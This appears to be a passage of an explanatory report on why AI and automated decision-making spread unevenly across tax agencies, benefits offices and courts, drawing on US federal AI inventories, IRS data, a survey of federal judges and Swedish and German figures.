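# Why AI adoption is uneven across government agencies and what that predicts

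## When does a government AI system hold authority?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as summarizing reports, triaging threats and checking benefit claims, but some public bodies use it far more than others. In the United States, 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 AI use cases in their 2025 inventories, five times the number in 2023, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings. A use case is one application of AI to one task, and agencies must publish an inventory of them each year. Five large agencies account for more than half of the use cases.

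A common account is that tax and benefits agencies automate quickly while courts lag. These agencies may have better data, or their officials may have less discretion to choose among lawful outcomes. The law may attach lighter consequences to their mistakes, or they may have more money, better access to software and longer queues. The correct explanation also bears on where more capable AI will first make decisions that bind people, and where it will face the fewest checks.

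Testing the account takes some vocabulary, since people use "AI" and "adoption" for several different things.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest kind is rules-based automation, in which software applies rules people have written, such as a benefit formula, and does not learn from data. Some authorities have calculated personal income tax this way since the 1970s, as Røhl (2022) notes in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, a Danish doctoral thesis.

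Machine learning software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, often by giving each case a score. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, runs such a system on claims from parents who stay home with a sick child. According to the law thesis *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning* (Hentschel Lund, 2024), the system flags possible fraud for officials to examine. Nobody wrote the patterns down, so an official may struggle to explain why the system flagged one parent and not another.

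Language models, the AI behind chatbots, read and write text. Typical government uses include writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports. Both are on a list of everyday uses in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to agencies for their AI inventories. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with little human direction. A benefits office could give an agent an incomplete claim and have it search the wage records, write to the employer and update the file.

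US federal agencies do not have to report rules-based automation, because an April 2025 OMB memorandum defines AI to exclude systems that run only on human-written rules. The definition is defensible, but a program that has granted and refused benefits by formula for forty years can be missing from the official lists as a result.

### Five levels of authority

A government AI system's power depends on its authority level, which is how far it goes toward making a decision. It may draft, rank, recommend, decide unless a person objects, or decide alone. The kind of software does not determine this level, so an old formula can refuse a claim without human review, and an advanced language model may only edit a caseworker's writing.

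Suppose a woman who has lost her job claims a monthly benefit. The office requires three payslips, but she uploads two. The rules let an official refuse an incomplete claim, give her more time, or accept other proof of her earnings.

When the system only drafts, a language model detects that the third payslip is missing and writes a letter asking the applicant for it. The caseworker can edit and send the letter, or discard it and accept a bank statement instead. He makes the decision and takes the blame if the letter is bad. The applicant cannot tell that software wrote it.

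A ranking system scores every claim and sorts them by score. If a woman files an incomplete claim, the system puts it in the group for closer checks, because incomplete claims have more often turned out wrong in the past. A caseworker still decides whether she gets the money, but the ranking has already determined how long she waits and how closely someone examines her file. No official made that choice about her in particular. She sees only a delay, but if her rent comes due in the meantime, the manager who adopted the ranking is to blame.

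At the recommending level, the caseworker's screen reads "refuse: incomplete evidence", with a button to accept. He makes the decision, and the claimant receives a refusal with his name on it. Anyone can blame him for accepting the recommendation, but he can answer, with some justification, that he had a long queue and the system is usually right. *Digital Discretion*, a study of software robots in Swedish social assistance, describes a hybrid of person and technology at work in such offices. This makes blame difficult to assign, because nobody can discipline a hybrid.

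The system may instead decide unless a person objects. It marks the claim for refusal and sends the letter on Friday evening if no caseworker has stopped it. Before, nothing happened until someone acted. Any fault now lies in failing to stop the refusal, and the staff on duty share it with the manager who chose the deadline. The claimant's letter may look the same as before, though possibly no one has read her claim.

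A system that decides claims alone can refuse an applicant seconds after she uploads a file with a payslip missing. A more helpful system would immediately ask for the payslip, or find her wages in the tax records and pay the claim. If the system refuses her, responsibility lies with the agency, the officials who approved the system and the people who built it, because no caseworker was involved. The refusal may include directions for an appeal.

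In Sweden, a faulty system stopped welfare payments for up to 70,000 unemployed people, according to *Sweden*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks automated decisions. The employment service promised to correct every wrong case if the person got in touch, so the job of finding the errors fell partly on the people who had lost money. More broadly, an audit by the Swedish NAO (2020), the national audit office, found that agencies that automate decisions had not clearly divided responsibility for the automated processes and did far too little to check whether the decisions were correct.

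One office can give an AI system different levels of authority for different decisions. It might let the software approve complete claims on its own but send every refusal to a caseworker, so a single label for a whole agency can mislead.

Engineers have long used a finer scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) carried the scale into their much-used paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The five authority levels map onto it roughly:

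| Authority level | Nearest levels on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|
| Drafts | No good match, because the scale concerns choices of action |
| Ranks | 2 and 3: the computer offers a full set of options, or narrows them to a few |
| Recommends | 4 and 5: it suggests one option, or carries that option out once a person approves |
| Decides unless a person objects | 6: a person has a limited time to veto |
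| Decides alone | 7 to 10: it acts, and informs the person always, on request, at its own choice or never |

The engineers' scale fits ranking only loosely, since a government ranking usually sorts people's cases and the scale covers sorting the options within one case. The 2000 paper also divides automated work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which is more useful for drafting than the scale. A drafting tool can do much of the gathering and analyzing while a person still makes the choice. Merging levels 7 to 10 loses little here, because they differ in what the computer tells its operator, and in a benefits office the person who most needs to be told is the claimant, whom the scale doesn't include.

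Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to any single scale of this sort because it implies that more automation must mean less human control, when an elevator or a camera gives its user plenty of both. Likewise, a government office could let software decide alone and still keep a good deal of control through logs, spot checks and quick human review before or after the output takes effect. An authority level shows who has to act for the outcome to change, but not how well anyone monitors the system.

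### Formal and de facto authority

The refusal of the payslip claim is an administrative decision, which *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) defines as a legally binding decision on what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. American lawyers call making such decisions adjudication, a word that also covers what courts do. A system has formal authority when the law lets its output count as the official decision. Systems that only draft, rank or recommend have no formal authority. If a system decides alone without formal authority, the agency is acting without legal power. If a system decides unless a person objects, whether it holds authority depends on whether the law accepts an official's silence as a decision.

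De facto authority is influence so strong that officials nearly always follow the system, whatever the law says. If caseworkers accept 995 of every 1,000 recommendations on claims, that suggests de facto authority, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped using their own judgment. The 995 recommendations may have been correct, or the caseworkers may not be reading the files.

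A better measure is reliance, which *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and two co-authors, 2025) defines as the rate at which people replace their own first judgment with the AI's. Measuring this is difficult because an office would have to record the caseworker's judgment before he saw the AI's recommendation. An agency could instead have a second official decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation, or insert some wrong recommendations and count how many caseworkers accept.

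There is some reason to expect officials to gradually start following a system's recommendations. Parasuraman and his co-authors observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and a caseworker who receives recommendations from a system becomes partly a monitor. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), which draws on research into how people work with automation, links higher levels of automation to lighter workloads but also to a greater chance that people miss failures. In law, one person Yu and Talwalkar's team interviewed described risk scores for reoffending that replace expert testimony. A defense lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer but can't question a score in the same way.

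A public-sector interviewee in the same study saw it differently, calling AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider" and saying that personal stories usually sway people more. The study had 16 interviewees, only two of them from law, so it shows that both patterns are plausible but not how common either is. The US federal label "high-impact AI" comes close to tracking de facto authority, since it depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a serious decision, with or without human oversight.

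### Three kinds of body

Agencies that process cases in bulk, such as tax offices and benefits agencies, are the first a claimant deals with. They decide mostly from forms and records, usually without meeting the person. The same agency applies the rules and pays or collects the money.

A tribunal inside an agency hears disputes about the agency's decisions. In the US Social Security system, a claimant whose claim has been refused can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge works for the agency that refused the claim but has legal protections for independence. The judge takes testimony and gives written reasons.

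An independent court is outside the agency. For example, a claimant who loses at Social Security's tribunal can sue in federal court, where a judge from a separate branch of government can overturn the agency's decision.

Tribunals are easy to misclassify because their work resembles a court's, but in the United States the parent agency lists their AI tools in its own inventory, next to the tools for processing claims. Only executive agencies have to keep an inventory, so the federal courts have no list to compare. The inventories therefore can't show that courts lag in adopting AI.

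### What counts as adoption

Adoption can mean the number of AI projects an agency has, the share of its work those projects do, or the authority they hold. An agency can rank high on one measure and low on another.

The number of projects is the easiest measure to find and to misread. Under OMB's instructions, agencies list systems in development, pilots, working systems and, for one more year, retired systems. They may report a common use once even when many offices share it, so a drafting tool that an entire department uses can count the same as a model that three analysts are testing. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the 2025 use cases with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage. Staff also may not use a tool their agency has bought, so Yu and Talwalkar's team distinguish an organization's adoption of a tool from each decision-maker's choice to consult it.

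The three meanings can differ widely in practice, as Swedish figures show. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, surveyed 13 agencies about their decisions in 2019. The agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies, and software made 121 million of them, about 82%, with no human involvement. None of the decisions used AI. A count of AI projects that decide cases would therefore have been zero for these agencies, even though rules-based software made most of their decisions.

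*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a framework for AI in government, classifies tax processing by predefined rules as an arrangement in which people keep the main say and directly supervise the software. The same figures count against this classification. People do keep their say over the rules, but in those 121 million cases nobody had a say in the individual decision.

AI proper seems to have normally had the opposite combination of many projects and little authority. Røhl cites two 2020 surveys, one of US federal agencies and one of agencies in the European Union, in which only about 5 to 10% of the AI examples concerned automated decisions on cases. Both surveys predate the spread of chatbots, and the share may have risen or fallen since.

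Even in current inventories, the number of use cases can be a misleading measure of AI adoption. The Social Security Administration reported 17 use cases for service delivery and benefits processing in 2025, which Brookings puts at 52% of its inventory, implying a total of about 33. The Justice Department reported 170 for law enforcement alone, out of roughly 315. Justice therefore lists nearly ten times as many use cases as one of the largest payers of benefits in the world, but these counts don't show how many cases the tools affect at either agency, or whether any of the tools decides a claim.

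## Do tax and benefits agencies really adopt AI faster than courts?

Social Security pays benefits to tens of millions of Americans, yet its 33 or so AI use cases are less than 1% of the US federal total. That share is surprisingly low if benefits agencies adopt AI quickly. It is low partly because use cases are a bad unit to count, and partly because the federal list doesn't include the software that decides most tax and benefit cases.

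### Project counts in the United States

The 2025 federal inventories list 3,611 AI use cases. Brookings puts the increase from 2024 at 69%, while other reports put it at 105%, because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from 1,757, while the 69% fits the 2,133 given in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026), although that article incorrectly calls the increase "more than double". The lower figure is probably an early tally that grew as more agencies filed. Government Executive also counts 56 agencies where Brookings counts 41, perhaps because even an agency that uses no AI has to notify OMB.

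Some of the growth in disclosed federal AI use comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported use cases to 425 in a year. A NASA spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributed the increase to fuller reporting, including research projects that NASA had previously left out, and said the agency's actual use had not changed much. Excluding NASA from both years, the federal total rose by about 51% rather than 70%.

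The totals of about 33 for Social Security and 315 for Justice are estimates calculated from percentages published by Brookings. Government Executive reports 314 for Justice. The same method gives totals within two of the reported figures for Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services, so the estimates for Homeland Security and Social Security should also be close.

| Agency | Use cases, 2025 | Main work |
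|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | Medical research, public health, public health insurance |
| NASA | 425 | Space and aeronautics |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | Hospitals and benefits for veterans |
| Energy | 340 | Research laboratories, nuclear weapons |
| Justice | 314 | Prosecution, federal police, prisons |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | Borders, immigration, disaster relief |
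| Social Security | about 33 | Pensions and disability benefits |

The Justice Department's high total is not evidence about courts, because the table does not include federal judges. The department investigates, prosecutes and imprisons people. It includes the immigration courts, which are agency tribunals, but over half of its use cases support law enforcement.

Whether benefits agencies rank near the top or the bottom depends on which agencies count as benefits agencies. Veterans Affairs pays pensions and disability benefits, and it has 11 times as many use cases as Social Security. But it also runs a hospital system, and 45% of its use cases support health and medical services. The department has 215 of the 445 use cases that agencies labeled high-impact, and that label is the closest thing in the inventory to a record of authority. The examples in Government Executive are a tool that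 summarizes clinical data, a call-center voice bot and a security tool, and none appears to decide claims. But in its latest AI strategy, quoted in Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026), the department says it expects AI to become capable of "preliminary adjudication" of benefit claims.

Many entries describe AI that agencies don't use yet or no longer use. Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of the entries (1,818 of 3,611), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reports that roughly 9% of projects had been retired.

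Agencies also disagree about what to list in their AI inventories. OMB told them to include a use case when in doubt. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Two offices at the Justice Department appear to have listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it high-impact. The inventories were already incomplete in late 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that 15 agencies update theirs to add missing information.

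### The tax agency's growing list

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, looks like a better example of rapid adoption. It reported 10 AI use cases in August 2022 and had 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of how the IRS uses and tracks AI.

The IRS's reported AI use cases grew about twelvefold, from 10 to 126, in under three years, but part of that increase came from late reporting. The auditors found 43 use cases that the IRS had started before August 2022 but did not include in its inventory until 2023 or later. Adding these to the original 10 gives about 53, so the real growth is closer to two and a half times. That is still quick, and the IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025.

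The other changes in the inventory have little to do with adoption. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for insider threats among users of its systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Staff deleted other entries after deciding they had never been AI. Federal guidance in 2023 required agencies to list every regression model (a statistical formula fitted to past data), however simple, but the 2024 guidance did not. An agency could therefore list a formula one year and remove it the next while still using it in the same way.

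Of the 126, the IRS had 77 in development and 49 in operation:

| Purpose | In development | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal efficiency | 45 | 14 |
| Tax compliance and fraud | 25 | 18 |
| Taxpayer services | 7 | 17 |

Most of the compliance tools rank cases or recommend actions. The AI gives a tax return a risk score or suggests an audit, and an official reviews the output and decides whether to pursue it. Even so, these tools are part of the agency's core work and affect whom it investigates.

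The services row contains 13 voice bots and chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions. They handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025. These bots make up about a tenth of the IRS list, and each counts as one use case, the same as a tool for reading résumés. The count of use cases therefore barely reflects the nearly fivefold rise in the bots' traffic, even though the bots are the only IRS AI that most taxpayers will knowingly encounter.

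The IRS's 126 use cases also come from an internal list. The agency may withhold some use cases from the public, and only 61 of the 126 were suitable for publication. Social Security's 33 come from a public list, so it is fairer to compare them with the IRS's 61. On that basis, the IRS has roughly twice as many AI projects as Social Security and a fifth as many as Justice, which has 314.

### Justice ahead of tax in the OECD's cases

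Tax agencies do no better in the best-known international collection of government AI use cases. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), sorts 200 cases into 11 functions of government. The cases cluster in public services, civic participation and justice. Justice has 25, compared with about 18 per function under an even split, while tax administration has comparatively few.

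The OECD offers reasons for this. Every ministry delivers services, while only one kind of agency handles tax, so public services were bound to collect many AI use cases. Strict rules on who may see and share tax data can also hold projects back. Courts have long backlogs and too few staff, and the OECD suggests that justice and law enforcement may have more comprehensive and structured data than other functions, although tax offices are usually said to have the better data.

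There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The OECD found its cases through desk research, meetings with officials and its existing collections of examples, and it warns that the results do not generalize to all government AI. Its justice category covers "access to justice" as well as how courts are run. Sixteen of the 25 justice cases involve services to the public, so a tool that helps tenants find legal advice would presumably count, even if courts did not use it.

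The OECD compared its findings with two larger databases, one of nearly 1,500 AI uses in the European Union and the other of about 700 AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean. In both, the leading categories are general public services, economic affairs, and public order and safety, which the OECD considers a similar trend. But these categories are almost useless for comparing tax agencies with courts. The databases use a United Nations classification that puts tax collection under general public services, along with much else, and combines courts with police under public order and safety. A country with 100 police systems and no court systems would still show heavy AI use in public order and safety.

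Tax agencies may also appear to use less AI than they do because their AI is old. Officials on an OECD working party suggested that narrow, traditional uses have become so ordinary that agencies no longer think to report them. The OECD thinks this may happen more in fields with long-standing systems, such as tax, but it can't say how much difference this makes, and it did find and include many such uses. Labels also vary between agencies. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a page that introduces the agency's inventory, uses "super intelligence" where other agencies write "AI", and dates the agency's use of it back more than 20 years, before today's chatbots existed.

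The OECD's survey of tax administrations is better evidence of whether they use AI at all, because every administration is asked the same question. Only 9% reported using AI in 2016, according to OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). By 2023 the share was 69%, with another 24% planning to use it, as the trade site Regfollower reports from OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond calculating tax toward predicting risk. Few tax administrations appear in the OECD's collection of cases, but that collection depends on which projects somebody thought worth submitting. The survey doesn't show how much each administration uses AI, however, because one with a single pilot answers yes, just like one that uses AI to score every return.

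### How US federal judges use AI

US courts publish no inventory of their AI use, so the best evidence about them is a survey. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 1,738 active federal judges and drew a random sample of 502, taking about 29% from each of four groups: bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle preliminary matters and some smaller cases), district judges (who run most trials) and appeals judges. They left out the Supreme Court. The survey ran from early December to December 19, 2025. One author is a federal district judge.

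A survey of judges received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%. Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the 12 AI tools listed, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Another 19.6% used AI monthly, 19.6% used it rarely, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools. The most widely used was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). Judges seem to adopt AI most readily when it is part of a product they already trust.

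The judges used AI most often for legal research (30.0%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). They were warier of using it for anything that goes into a case file. Only 1.8% had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, compared with 7.3% for letters, emails and articles. Some said they used AI to inform decisions (4.5%) or to make them (1.8%, or two of the 110 judges who answered). The survey did not define "make decisions", so those two judges may have meant anything from testing a conclusion to adopting one.

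The three larger groups of judges differ somewhat:

| | Bankruptcy judges | Magistrate judges | District judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 31 | 32 | 43 |
| Use AI weekly or daily | 32.2% | 21.9% | 13.9% |
| Never use AI at work | 35.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Attended court-provided AI training | 36.7% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 6.7% | 26.7% | 26.2% |

The gap between 32.2% and 13.9% reflects answers from only ten judges in one group and six in the other, too few to show that the type of work explains it. That explanation is plausible, since bankruptcy relies on forms and schedules of debts, which could make its judges the most comfortable with software. The table leaves out appeals judges because only six of them replied.

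Of the judges who answered, 38.9% said their court administration had offered AI training, and about three quarters of those attended. Another 45.5% said it had offered none, and 15.7% weren't sure. Judges' policies for law clerks and other staff varied widely. A third permitted AI in chambers, including 7.4% who encouraged it, while 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. These labels are loose, since one judge who formally prohibited AI let clerks use it for legal research in Westlaw, and one who "permitted and encouraged" it barred AI from generating the content of orders. Overall, judges were evenly divided between optimism and concern about AI.

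The figures for judges' staff are less reliable, because the judges reported them and a few said they didn't know. They said that 39.8% of chambers used AI for legal research, a higher share than among the judges themselves, and that 45% did not use AI at all. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake. Another judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who did and who passed on the results.

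The 61.6% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but the roughly 390 judges who didn't reply add more uncertainty. If none of them had ever used an AI tool, the true figure for the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but nobody knows whether judges who like AI or judges who dislike it were more likely to reply. Some answers also conflict with each other. In a later question, 51% of judges said they don't use AI in their work, but 15 of these had already reported using a listed tool, including three who used one weekly. A cautious reader could therefore put the share of judges who acknowledge using AI at about half.

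These results don't show whether judges lag behind tax officials or are level with them, because 61.6% is a share of individual judges and 69% is a share of whole tax administrations. Under the tax survey's standard, the US federal courts would count as one organization that had adopted AI as soon as a single court ran a pilot. There seems to be no survey of individual tax examiners or benefits caseworkers to compare with the survey of judges.

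Evidence of a lag is stronger for courts as institutions. *Government Legal Department Report* (Brunette, 2025) summarizes a survey of staff in US courts and government legal offices. More than half said their organizations had no plans to use generative AI (the kind that produces text and images), and 36% described their agency's attitude to it as pessimistic or apocalyptic. The publisher, Thomson Reuters, owns Westlaw and has an interest in portraying courts as behind. But some judges likewise told Jaitley and colleagues that their districts had approved hardly any AI tools and that they used whatever came with Westlaw. So far, AI adoption in US courts has mostly been by individual judges, without formal projects that would be listed in an inventory.

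AI-text detection could catch use of this kind. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector over more than 3,000 public documents from ten government-related sources in the United States and China. It flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021, but by 2026 it flagged an average of about 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones. None of the sources was a court or tax agency. The method would work fairly well for courts, because judges publish their reasoning, but badly for tax offices, because a tax decision is a letter to one person. Detectors also make mistakes, and could miss a single judge's lightly edited draft.

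### Decisions with no human involved

Counting decisions gives the common account much more support. In the Swedish audit, software alone made 82% of the decisions, but none of that software was AI. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, software processed 18% of income tax cases from start to finish in 2025, according to a government reply published by the Landtag, the state parliament. According to the same reply, a risk-management system that the government does not count as AI handled those cases, and the AI that the tax offices do use neither processes returns automatically nor triggers automated processing.

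The two percentages are hard to compare because the Swedish one covers every kind of decision at 13 agencies, while the German one covers a single kind of tax return in one state. An income tax return with several deductions is harder to settle by formula than a routine monthly payment. Neither figure measures the share of work that software does. The cases a system can finish alone are usually the easy ones, so officials in Stuttgart could hand over 18% of their cases and save much less than 18% of their time.

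American courts have nothing close to this. At most two of 110 federal judges in a survey said they used AI to make decisions, and nothing in the replies suggests that a ruling went out without a judge. The survey didn't cover state courts, where most American judges sit, and some court systems abroad automated early. But for the bodies with figures, the gap between 18% or 82% and roughly zero is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

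Tax and benefits agencies lead courts in automation because software decides many of their cases without a person. Most of that software predates the current wave of AI and isn't included in counts of AI projects, where these agencies have no clear lead. Tax agencies are modestly ahead in their use of AI itself. The IRS uses it to rank returns and recommend audits, which gives AI more authority than the legal research judges mostly use it for.

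The evidence is weaker for benefits agencies than for tax agencies. It comes mainly from Sweden, and the US inventories lack the data needed to repeat the Swedish calculation for Social Security. On OMB's form, agencies report what problem an AI system solves, who built it and whether it handles personal information, but not how many cases it is used in or how many it closes by itself.

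## How much does it matter who holds the data?

Tax agencies may lead in automated decisions because others collect their data for them. Employers, banks and other payers tell the IRS directly what they paid and to whom, which is called third-party reporting. The IRS received almost 4.6 billion of these reports in fiscal 2024, about 17 for every return or other form it processed.

Most of the reports hold the same few facts in the same places. An employer reports a worker's wages and the tax it withheld, and a bank reports the interest it paid. Each report also includes the person's taxpayer number, which is also on her tax return. Software can therefore gather every report about one person and add up the amounts without interpreting anything.

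### Finding a mistake by subtraction

Suppose a woman has a main job, a small second job and a savings account, but declares only the main job on her tax return.

| | Payers reported | She declared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | $70,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Second job | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Bank interest | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total | $75,500 | $70,000 | $5,500 |

If her top tax rate is 22%, the missing $5,500 adds $1,210 in tax. But her second employer also reported withholding $300 from her pay, which she never claimed as a credit. The proposed tax is $910, plus interest for paying late.

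According to the IRS help page *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, a tax examiner checks the discrepancy before any letter goes out. The letter lists the payers' figures beside the taxpayer's and proposes a change, but it is not yet a bill. The taxpayer has 30 days to agree or to explain why the figures are wrong, perhaps because the savings account is her mother's. If she doesn't reply, the IRS sends a Statutory Notice of Deficiency, which it must do before it can charge the tax. The software's output is only a recommendation, but once the letter is mailed, the taxpayer has to act.

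The IRS closed 987,460 of these matching cases in fiscal 2025 and assessed an extra $5.9 billion, or about $6,000 a case, according to *Compliance presence*, part of its annual data book. It closed about half as many audits (497,621), but auditors recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, or roughly $54,000 an audit. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the IRS doesn't always end up charging what an auditor recommends. Still, matching handles many small errors cheaply, while finding large sums takes auditors.

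In another program, the IRS uses payers' reports to write returns for some people who filed none, then charges them tax, interest and penalties based on those returns. It closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal 2025.

Third-party reporting also affects what people declare, because they know which income the agency can see. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport 1% of income when payers both report it and withhold tax, 6% when payers report it without withholding, and 55% when there is little or no reporting, as with most sole proprietors.

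These differences are the best evidence that data matter in their own right, because they arise inside one agency. A salaried nurse and a self-employed plumber deal with the same tax agency, with the same budget and the same Congress overseeing it. The IRS can check nearly all of the nurse's income by subtraction, but it has to audit the plumber to check his. The comparison is imperfect because the plumber's return also raises questions of judgment, such as how much of the cost of his van counts as a business expense.

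When no payer reports to them, some tax agencies create their own data. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, France compares aerial images with owners' declarations to find undeclared building work, and Greece looks for undeclared swimming pools in satellite images. This work needs machine learning because the images aren't labelled, whereas matching reported figures needs only arithmetic.

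### Audit results as training data

After an audit closes, a tax agency has both the original return and the auditor's finding, which data scientists call a label. Machine learning software can use thousands of labeled returns to find which combinations of entries tend to precede a correction, and then score new returns. Without labels, software can look only for unusual returns, many of which are correct, such as one from a family with an enormous hospital bill.

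The agency's choice of which returns to audit also matters. A model trained only on ordinary audits would learn little about the kinds of return that nobody had found suspicious. The IRS addresses this with its National Research Program, which audits a statistically representative set of taxpayers. The agency's older scoring formula, the Discriminant Index Function, depends on those audits.

The IRS makes less use of this advantage in its newer models. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), examined the AI that helps select returns for audit from individuals, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships. The IRS had trained these models on current, unlabeled returns and did not routinely feed audit results back into them.

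Timing is part of the reason. For tax year 2021, the first audits of individual returns could start in October 2022, and the model last ran in February 2023. Only audits that opened and closed within those few months could have provided data for the model. For large businesses and partnerships, the audits that closed in fiscal 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

Timing is a poor excuse for later years, though. Results that arrive too late for the 2021 model could still improve the 2023 one, and auditors already record each adjustment by issue and amount. TIGTA suggested that the IRS stop the model from recommending issues that repeatedly produce no adjustment, and add issues that auditors keep finding on their own.

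The IRS tested the models before launch, using pilots and old audit results, but had no adequate process for checking them afterward. The corporate model had been in use since March 2021, yet the division that runs it had no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. The agency could point to savings from another model, which sorts returns that staff used to sort by hand. This freed 14 people to conduct audits, and managers estimated that they could bring in about $26.1 million a year. But that figure measures the value of 14 more auditors and doesn't show that the model sorts returns better than they did.

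A pilot of another model, meant to choose individual returns to audit, shows why audit results matter. The model produced more tax per hour of audit work, but also more audits that found nothing to change. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the agency values leaving honest taxpayers alone, and managers had not decided whether to use the model. The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendation to use audit results, subject to staffing, and the recommendation is listed as open on the federal inspectors' public list.

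The IRS therefore has better labels than most public bodies, but it has been slow to use them. Its data explain why it can automate, but not how well it does so.

### Benefits claims and court files

A benefits office often needs facts that nobody sends it in a standard form. The amount a family receives may depend on who lives in the home, the rent and the family's savings. These can change in any month, for example when a partner moves out or a landlord raises the rent. Payers' reports help only partly, because an annual total doesn't show whether a claimant earned the money while receiving benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme ignored this problem by averaging people's income over time.

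Data can also vary between programs at a single agency. Social Security calculates retirement pensions from the earnings employers have reported over a person's working life, which suits a formula. Disability claims are harder to reduce to a formula because the agency needs medical records, often from several doctors who disagree, and has to judge what work the person can still do. The data explanation would therefore predict early automation of pensions and slow automation of disability claims, so "benefits agencies" is too broad a category for it.

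Court files are even less like tax returns, because they consist mostly of long texts such as pleadings, witness statements and transcripts. The police, the prosecutor, the trial court and the appeals court may each keep their own files. Justice records often don't exist in usable form or are still on paper, according to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*. The OECD's suggestion that justice may have unusually well-structured data could still be true if courts keep tidy records of dates, parties and charges, while the arguments and evidence remain in documents. Some countries have built national court databases, which make files easier to find.

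A judgment records what the judge decided, not whether the decision was right, so even a perfect database of judgments would lack labels for correctness. Appeals help a little, but only some losing parties appeal, and a higher court may reverse a ruling because it reads the law differently. A model trained on past judgments therefore learns to predict what judges decide, including their mistakes.

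A bank record can show whether the $1,500 of interest existed, but no record can show whether a burglar should have received three years or four. An audit finding is also one official's opinion, though, and a taxpayer may accept it because fighting it would cost more than the tax.

### Why tax agencies still rely on old software

Data are not the whole explanation for uneven adoption, because tax agencies have plenty but don't seem as far ahead in machine learning as in simple matching. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reports that abundant structured data have let tax agencies automate work and assess risk for years, but that most of their efforts still use rules-based automation. The OECD attributes this to the complicated law around taxpayer data, which makes newer methods harder to adopt.

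Secrecy law can make training a model harder than matching records. In the matching example, the agency needs only one woman's records to compare her return with her payers' reports, and its own staff can write the rule. To train a model, the agency may have to copy millions of people's records into a new system and use them for a purpose the original law didn't mention. If a contractor builds the model, the contractor's staff may need to see the records. If the agency uses a language model on a company's servers, lawyers have to decide whether sending a return there counts as disclosing it.

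A simpler explanation, which the OECD doesn't rule out, is that an agency whose data let it find mistakes by subtraction has less reason to buy more sophisticated tools. Excellent data may therefore speed up automation but slow down AI adoption, which would fit the finding that tax agencies automate many decisions without having the most AI projects.

Secrecy law hasn't kept machine learning out of tax administrations. According to the OECD, most were using AI by 2023, mainly to detect fraud and evasion, because the software can find patterns that nobody has written a rule for. But an agency with one AI project counts as a user, so most of the work may still run on older software.

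### What language models can and can't replace

Language models reduce the advantage of having tidy data because they can produce it from untidy documents. If a claimant uploads a photographed payslip, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter, a model can find the month, gross pay, rent and diagnosis and enter them in a form. An ordinary formula can then calculate the benefit. Employers and banks already fill in such forms for the tax agency.

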